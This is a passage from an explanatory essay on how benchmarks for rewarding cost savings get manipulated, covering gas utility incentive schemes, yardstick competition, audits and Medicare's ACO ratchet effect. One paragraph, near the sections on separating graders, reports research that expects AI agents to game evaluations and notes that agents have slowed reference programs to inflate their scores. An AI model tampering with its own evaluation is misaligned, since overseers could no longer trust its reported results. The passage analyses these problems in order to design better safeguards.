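If the company's share of measured savings falls from one half to one-fifth, it gains $200,000 instead of $500,000 from another $1 million of measured saving. Suppose raising R by $1 million would cost the company $300,000 in staff time and legal risk. Raising R would be profitable at a share of one half but not at one-fifth. However, at one-fifth the company would also give up a real saving of $1 million that took $300,000 of effort to find. A smaller share can stop manipulation without stopping improvement only if manipulation costs the company more than improvement does.

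The fourth rule has a tolerance band. A company that expects to save $1 million has no reason to make a small change to either R or C, but beyond $2 million it earns the usual 50 cents on the dollar. The last rule creates a much stronger incentive at the edge of the band. If a company saved exactly $2 million, raising the reference by ten cents a unit would earn it $1.05 million, compared with $50,000 if there were no band.

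Caps and bands also give companies a reason to move costs from one year to another, as Costello and Wilson warn. Suppose the company saves $4 million this year and $2 million next year. With the cap, it earns $1.5 million and then $1 million. If it brings forward $1 million of next year's costs, it saves $3 million and earns $1.5 million each year. Its customers pay an extra $0.5 million, although the total fuel cost is the same.

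Costello and Wilson therefore advise against caps and wide bands. If a reference is too generous, they would rather subtract a fixed sum from it. Taking $1 million off R would halve the company's current reward but still let it keep 50 cents of every further dollar it saved. This is good advice when the company can't move R, but if it can, a cap at least limits how much it can gain by doing so.

A generous reference can hurt customers even if nobody manipulates it. If the company would have spent $98.5 million without the scheme, the scheme has saved only $0.5 million, but the company receives a reward of $1 million.

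### Grading each firm on the others' costs

Taking the company's own purchases out of the average removes its direct weight in R, but the company can still move R by affecting what others pay. Suppose the company makes 30% of the purchases in the average and bids up the price of scarce fuel, so that it pays 20 cents more per unit and everyone else pays 50 cents more. If the average includes the company's purchases, R rises by 41 cents and the company's reward rises by $105,000. Excluding them increases those gains to 50 cents and $150,000, which makes this kind of manipulation more profitable.

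Shleifer's yardstick competition pays each firm the average cost of the others, so the firm keeps the whole difference between that average and its own cost. Suppose four identical companies each spend $98 million. If one cuts its spending to $97 million, it still receives $98 million and keeps the extra $1 million. If all four do so, each receives $97 million and the customers get the benefit. Shleifer showed that in equilibrium each firm makes the socially efficient effort to cut its costs, stopping only when another dollar of effort would save less than a dollar.

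The four companies could also agree not to look for savings. Each would keep receiving $98 million and avoid the effort. Any one of them could earn more for a while by cutting its costs, but the others would probably respond by doing the same, so the agreement might last.

*Design of Yardstick Competition and Consumer Prices* (Dijkstra, Haan and Mulder, 2015) tested this with students who played the managers of regulated monopolies for at least 20 rounds. Each manager chose a cost level from 1 to 20 and earned the firm's profit plus a personal benefit, which was largest at a cost of 12 because cutting costs takes effort. A manager acting alone should choose a cost of about 12 times the firm's own weight in the reference, while managers who collude should all choose 12.

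The first set of tests used two firms, one twice the size of the other:

| What sets the price | Predicted price without collusion | Average price in the experiment | Rounds with full collusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average cost, weighted by size | 6.67 | 10.76 | 43% |
| Simple average cost | 6.00 | 10.99 | 71% |
| The other firm's cost | 1.00 | 9.80 | 56% |
| The lowest cost | 12.00 | 11.65 | 92% |

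Shleifer's method produced the lowest price, but 9.80 is much closer to the collusive price of 12 than to the predicted price of 1. Its advantage over the weighted average was small enough to be due to chance. Comparing every firm with the cheapest one led to the highest price. Under that rule, if the cheapest firm cuts its costs by a dollar, it also lowers its own price by a dollar, so it gains nothing.

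Dijkstra and colleagues then compared the weighted average with Shleifer's method in five industries of two or three firms. When the managers didn't fully collude, the average price was 7.29 with Shleifer's method and 8.61 with the weighted average, so removing a firm's own data did help. Over all rounds, the average prices were closer, at 9.71 and 10.32 respectively, which is only weak evidence of a difference. Collusion was probably easier than in real life, because the students could chat anonymously and nobody fined them for fixing costs.

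The method also depends on a fair comparison. If one of the four companies serves a mountainous area where supplies cost $5 million more, it will make a loss however well its managers run it. Shleifer's method can allow for differences that the regulator can observe, such as terrain, but only if the firm can't choose them. Shleifer compared the method to Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people, which pays hospitals a set amount for each type of diagnosis. A hospital can't change the average cost of treating a condition very much, but it may be able to raise its payment by recording a more serious condition.

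### References fixed in advance

A regulator can instead fix R at $100 million before the year begins, so nothing the company does later can change it. But if the market price falls by $5 a unit, the company's cost drops to $93 million without any effort and its reward rises to $3.5 million. If the price rises by $5, the company pays a penalty of $1.5 million. Baselines built from past figures are also safe from manipulation only if the party didn't know the figures would count in time to change them, and the HFC-23 ceilings were weak in this respect.

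Linking R to a market index removes most of this luck, but the regulator still has to decide which quantities to use. Suppose the company can buy in the north, where the index is $99 and the best offer is $98, or in the south, where the index is $101 and the best offer is $98.50. If R depends on where the company buys, as it does at SoCalGas, the company shows a saving of $1 a unit in the north and $2.50 in the south, so it will buy in the south, although the fuel costs more there. If the regulator fixes an equal mix of the two indices in advance, R is $100 wherever the company buys. The company then saves $2 in the north and $1.50 in the south, so it buys in the north. Costello and Wilson use a similar example with two gas basins.

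A fixed mix can go out of date as well. If a pipeline failure raises the southern index to $121, R rises to $110. The company can then earn $6 million just by buying everything in the north for $98.

Costello and Wilson call for a benchmark that is exogenous and adaptive. A formula agreed in advance should adjust for things the utility can't control, such as demand and market prices, but not for where or when the utility bought. PG&E's prescribed list of purchases works roughly like this. A more detailed formula can be fairer, but it is harder to check and leads to more disputes. Costello and Wilson accept that no good formula may exist for some utilities, and that an incentive scheme may then be the wrong choice.

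Of the 15 schemes summarised, five were classified as exogenous, nine as not exogenous and one as unknown. Five may be too many, because Avista and Superior could have influenced their references beforehand, although neither could change its reference during the year. Avista, in Oregon, used quantities based on its own purchases from the previous year, and Superior, in Wisconsin, used the volumes in its own supply plan.

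### Outside sources, audits and separate graders

An outside source protects the reference only if the party can't influence, choose or corrupt it. SoCalGas could influence the published indices to some extent, because its own trades were part of the data. Letting the party choose can be a problem even if every source is accurate. If our company can choose at the end of the year between an index of $100 and one of $100.80, the choice is worth $400,000.

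A source can also contain false information. State Utility Forecasting Group's *Natural Gas Purchase Incentive Regulation and Benchmarking* (2005) reports that FERC fined several companies for submitting false information to raise gas prices. Enron also agreed to pay $35 million to settle charges that it had tried to manipulate prices at Henry Hub, a major US gas trading point, on one day in July 2001. A utility whose benchmark depended on such prices could have benefited without doing anything wrong.

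Using **multiple sources** can limit how far the company moves the benchmark. If R is the average of two indices and the company can add $1 to one of them, R rises by only 50 cents. But if both publishers survey the same traders about the same deals, one distorted deal could add $1 to both. The sources are independent if a false report to one would leave the other unchanged. Panels of AI judges are only partly independent, because the judges tend to make the same mistakes.

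**Audits** can deter manipulation as well as correct it. If raising R by $1 million earns the company $0.5 million and auditors catch one case in ten, the penalty, including repayment, has to exceed $5 million to make manipulation unprofitable on average. Auditors also have to examine the right evidence. Costello and Wilson found that most reviews of gas utilities did little more than check the costs and the arithmetic. Such a review of our company would find the fuel bought in the south at $2.50 below the index but miss the cheaper offer in the north, which the company may not have recorded.

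California's ratepayer advocates compared SoCalGas's costs with its benchmark and concluded that the company had saved customers $172.4 million in 2001–02. But SoCalGas had stored a lot of gas before July 2001, when prices were mostly above $10, and very little afterwards, when they fell below $4. It couldn't have been sure that prices would fall, and after the previous winter it had good reason to fill its storage early. But because the benchmark followed SoCalGas's timing, the comparison could not show whether that timing was sensible. A good test of an audit is whether its result would change if the party had turned down a better option.

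**Separating the grader** means the party hands over its work but can't reach the reference, the clock or the scoring rules. It was the most effective single measure in Thaman's tests. An evaluator can check the separation by listing everything the grader reads and seeing whether the party can change any of it besides its own answer. A time limit calculated from the hardware easily passes this check.

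Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, conjecture that sufficiently capable AI agents will go from exploiting gaps in an evaluation to degrading the evaluation itself. They have only a partial formal argument for this, but agents have already done something similar by slowing down reference programs. Separating the benchmark from the party being graded also doesn't widen what the grader checks. Wang and Huang assume that many pairs of tools an agent can combine create something new to check. Going from 10 tools to 20 raises the number of pairs from 45 to 190, so a developer who only doubles the number of checks will cover a smaller share of what can go wrong.

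### How Medicare's benchmark penalises savings

In most of these cases, a party moves the benchmark to look better. But a healthcare provider in the Medicare Shared Savings Program can make its own benchmark harder to beat by performing well. Accountable care organizations (ACOs) are groups of doctors, hospitals and other providers that coordinate their patients' care. If an ACO in the program spends less than its benchmark, it receives a share of the difference. The program covers 511 ACOs and 12.6 million patients, according to Legal 500's *CMS Finalizes Major Changes Designed To Grow The Medicare Shared Savings Program* (2026).

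Suppose an ACO has a benchmark of $100 million a year, spends $98 million and keeps half of the saving, so it earns $1 million a year. When its agreement ends, Medicare calculates a new benchmark from the ACO's spending in the last three years. Leaving aside growth and other adjustments, the new benchmark is $98 million, and the ACO earns nothing for continuing to spend $98 million. The federal agency that runs Medicare calls this the "ratchet effect" (CMS, 2026).

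If the ACO saves an extra $1 million in only one of the three years, it earns $500,000 immediately, but its next benchmark falls by about $333,000. The ACO then loses the whole $500,000 if that benchmark applies for three years, or $833,000 if it applies for five.

ACOs seem to respond to this. *Participation and Spending in the Medicare Shared Savings Program* (Cappello, 2026) uses a 2019 rule change to compare years that affect an ACO's next benchmark with years that don't. Savings were about one percentage point higher in the years that don't affect it. The data cover 2013 to 2022, including the pandemic, but the statistical model removes effects that all ACOs shared in a given year.

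Medicare softens the ratchet by moving the benchmark part of the way towards average spending in the ACO's region. If H is the ACO's own past spending, G is the regional average and λ is the weight on the region, the new benchmark is

H + λ(G − H)

The ratchet has its full effect when λ is zero. Setting λ to 1 stops the ACO's past spending from directly affecting its benchmark, but it also rewards an ACO that already spent less than the regional average, even if it changes nothing. For example, if λ is one half, an ACO that has always spent $95 million in a region where the average is $100 million gets a benchmark of $97.5 million. Cappello found that ACOs whose benchmarks rose because of this adjustment were about 75% less likely to leave the program. Some of them may have stayed because their benchmarks were easy to beat.

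The ratchet also operates regionally. Medicare updates each ACO's benchmark partly by the region's spending growth, which includes spending on the ACO's own patients. If an ACO treats 40% of the region's patients and slows its own spending growth by 2 percentage points, regional growth falls by about 0.8 points. Wakely's *Medicare Shared Savings Program Proposed Updates* (2022) notes that this worried ACOs with a large market share, as well as those in regions where ACOs together treat many of the patients. Excluding an ACO's own patients from the regional figure would help the first group but not the second, because other ACOs would still be slowing the region's growth.

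For agreements starting in 2024 or later, CMS added a growth rate that ACOs can't influence once it is set. Under the regulation, *Accountable Care Prospective Trend (ACPT)*, CMS bases the rate on its actuaries' forecasts and fixes it at the start of each agreement. The rate makes up one-third of the benchmark update, according to *Prospective Trends in the Medicare Shared Savings Program* (2025), a guide from NAACOS, the ACOs' trade association. National and regional growth make up the rest. If the forecast is 5% and ACOs slow actual growth to 4% nationally and in every region, benchmarks rise by 4.33%.

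The forecasts soon proved too low. In May 2026 NAACOS complained in *Flawed Benchmark Policy Taxes Accountable Care's Most Successful Providers* (2026) that the 2024 forecast had missed actual growth by 94%. CMS reduced the forecast's weight for that year, but NAACOS said ACOs still lost $187 million in shared savings. It estimated that the error for 2025 could cost them more than $700 million. NAACOS was campaigning for a change, so its figures may be high, but CMS also thought the errors serious enough to act on.

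In November 2026 CMS adopted new rules, which National Law Review's *What CMS's 2027 Fee Schedule Changes Mean for Shared Savings Program ACOs* (2026) summarises. Two of them deal with the starting benchmark for agreements that begin in 2027 or later:

- An adjustment that gives ACOs credit for earlier savings rises from 50% to 75%. In the simplified example, the ACO whose benchmark fell by $2 million would get back $1.5 million of it instead of $1 million.
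- The maximum regional weight falls from 50% to 35% for lower-spending ACOs in the track with the highest rewards, starting with their second agreement. The ACO that has always spent $95 million would have a benchmark of $96.75 million instead of $97.5 million. At that track's 75% share, its reward for changing nothing would fall from $1.88 million to $1.31 million.

CMS also limited the effect of inaccurate forecasts. For agreements starting in 2027 or later, the forecast rate can't be more than 1 percentage point below actual national growth or more than 1.5 points above it. Since the forecast has a weight of one-third, one that is too low can now reduce a benchmark's growth by only about a third of a point a year. CMS applied the lower limit, but not the upper one, retroactively to ACOs that started in 2024, 2025 or 2026. These ACOs are protected from forecasts that are much too low and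 still benefit from any that are too high.

The upper limit brings back part of the ratchet for new agreements. If the forecast is 5% and ACOs slow growth to 3% everywhere, they have together saved more than the rule allows for, so the limit reduces the forecast rate to 4.5%. Benchmarks then rise by 3.5% instead of 3.67%.
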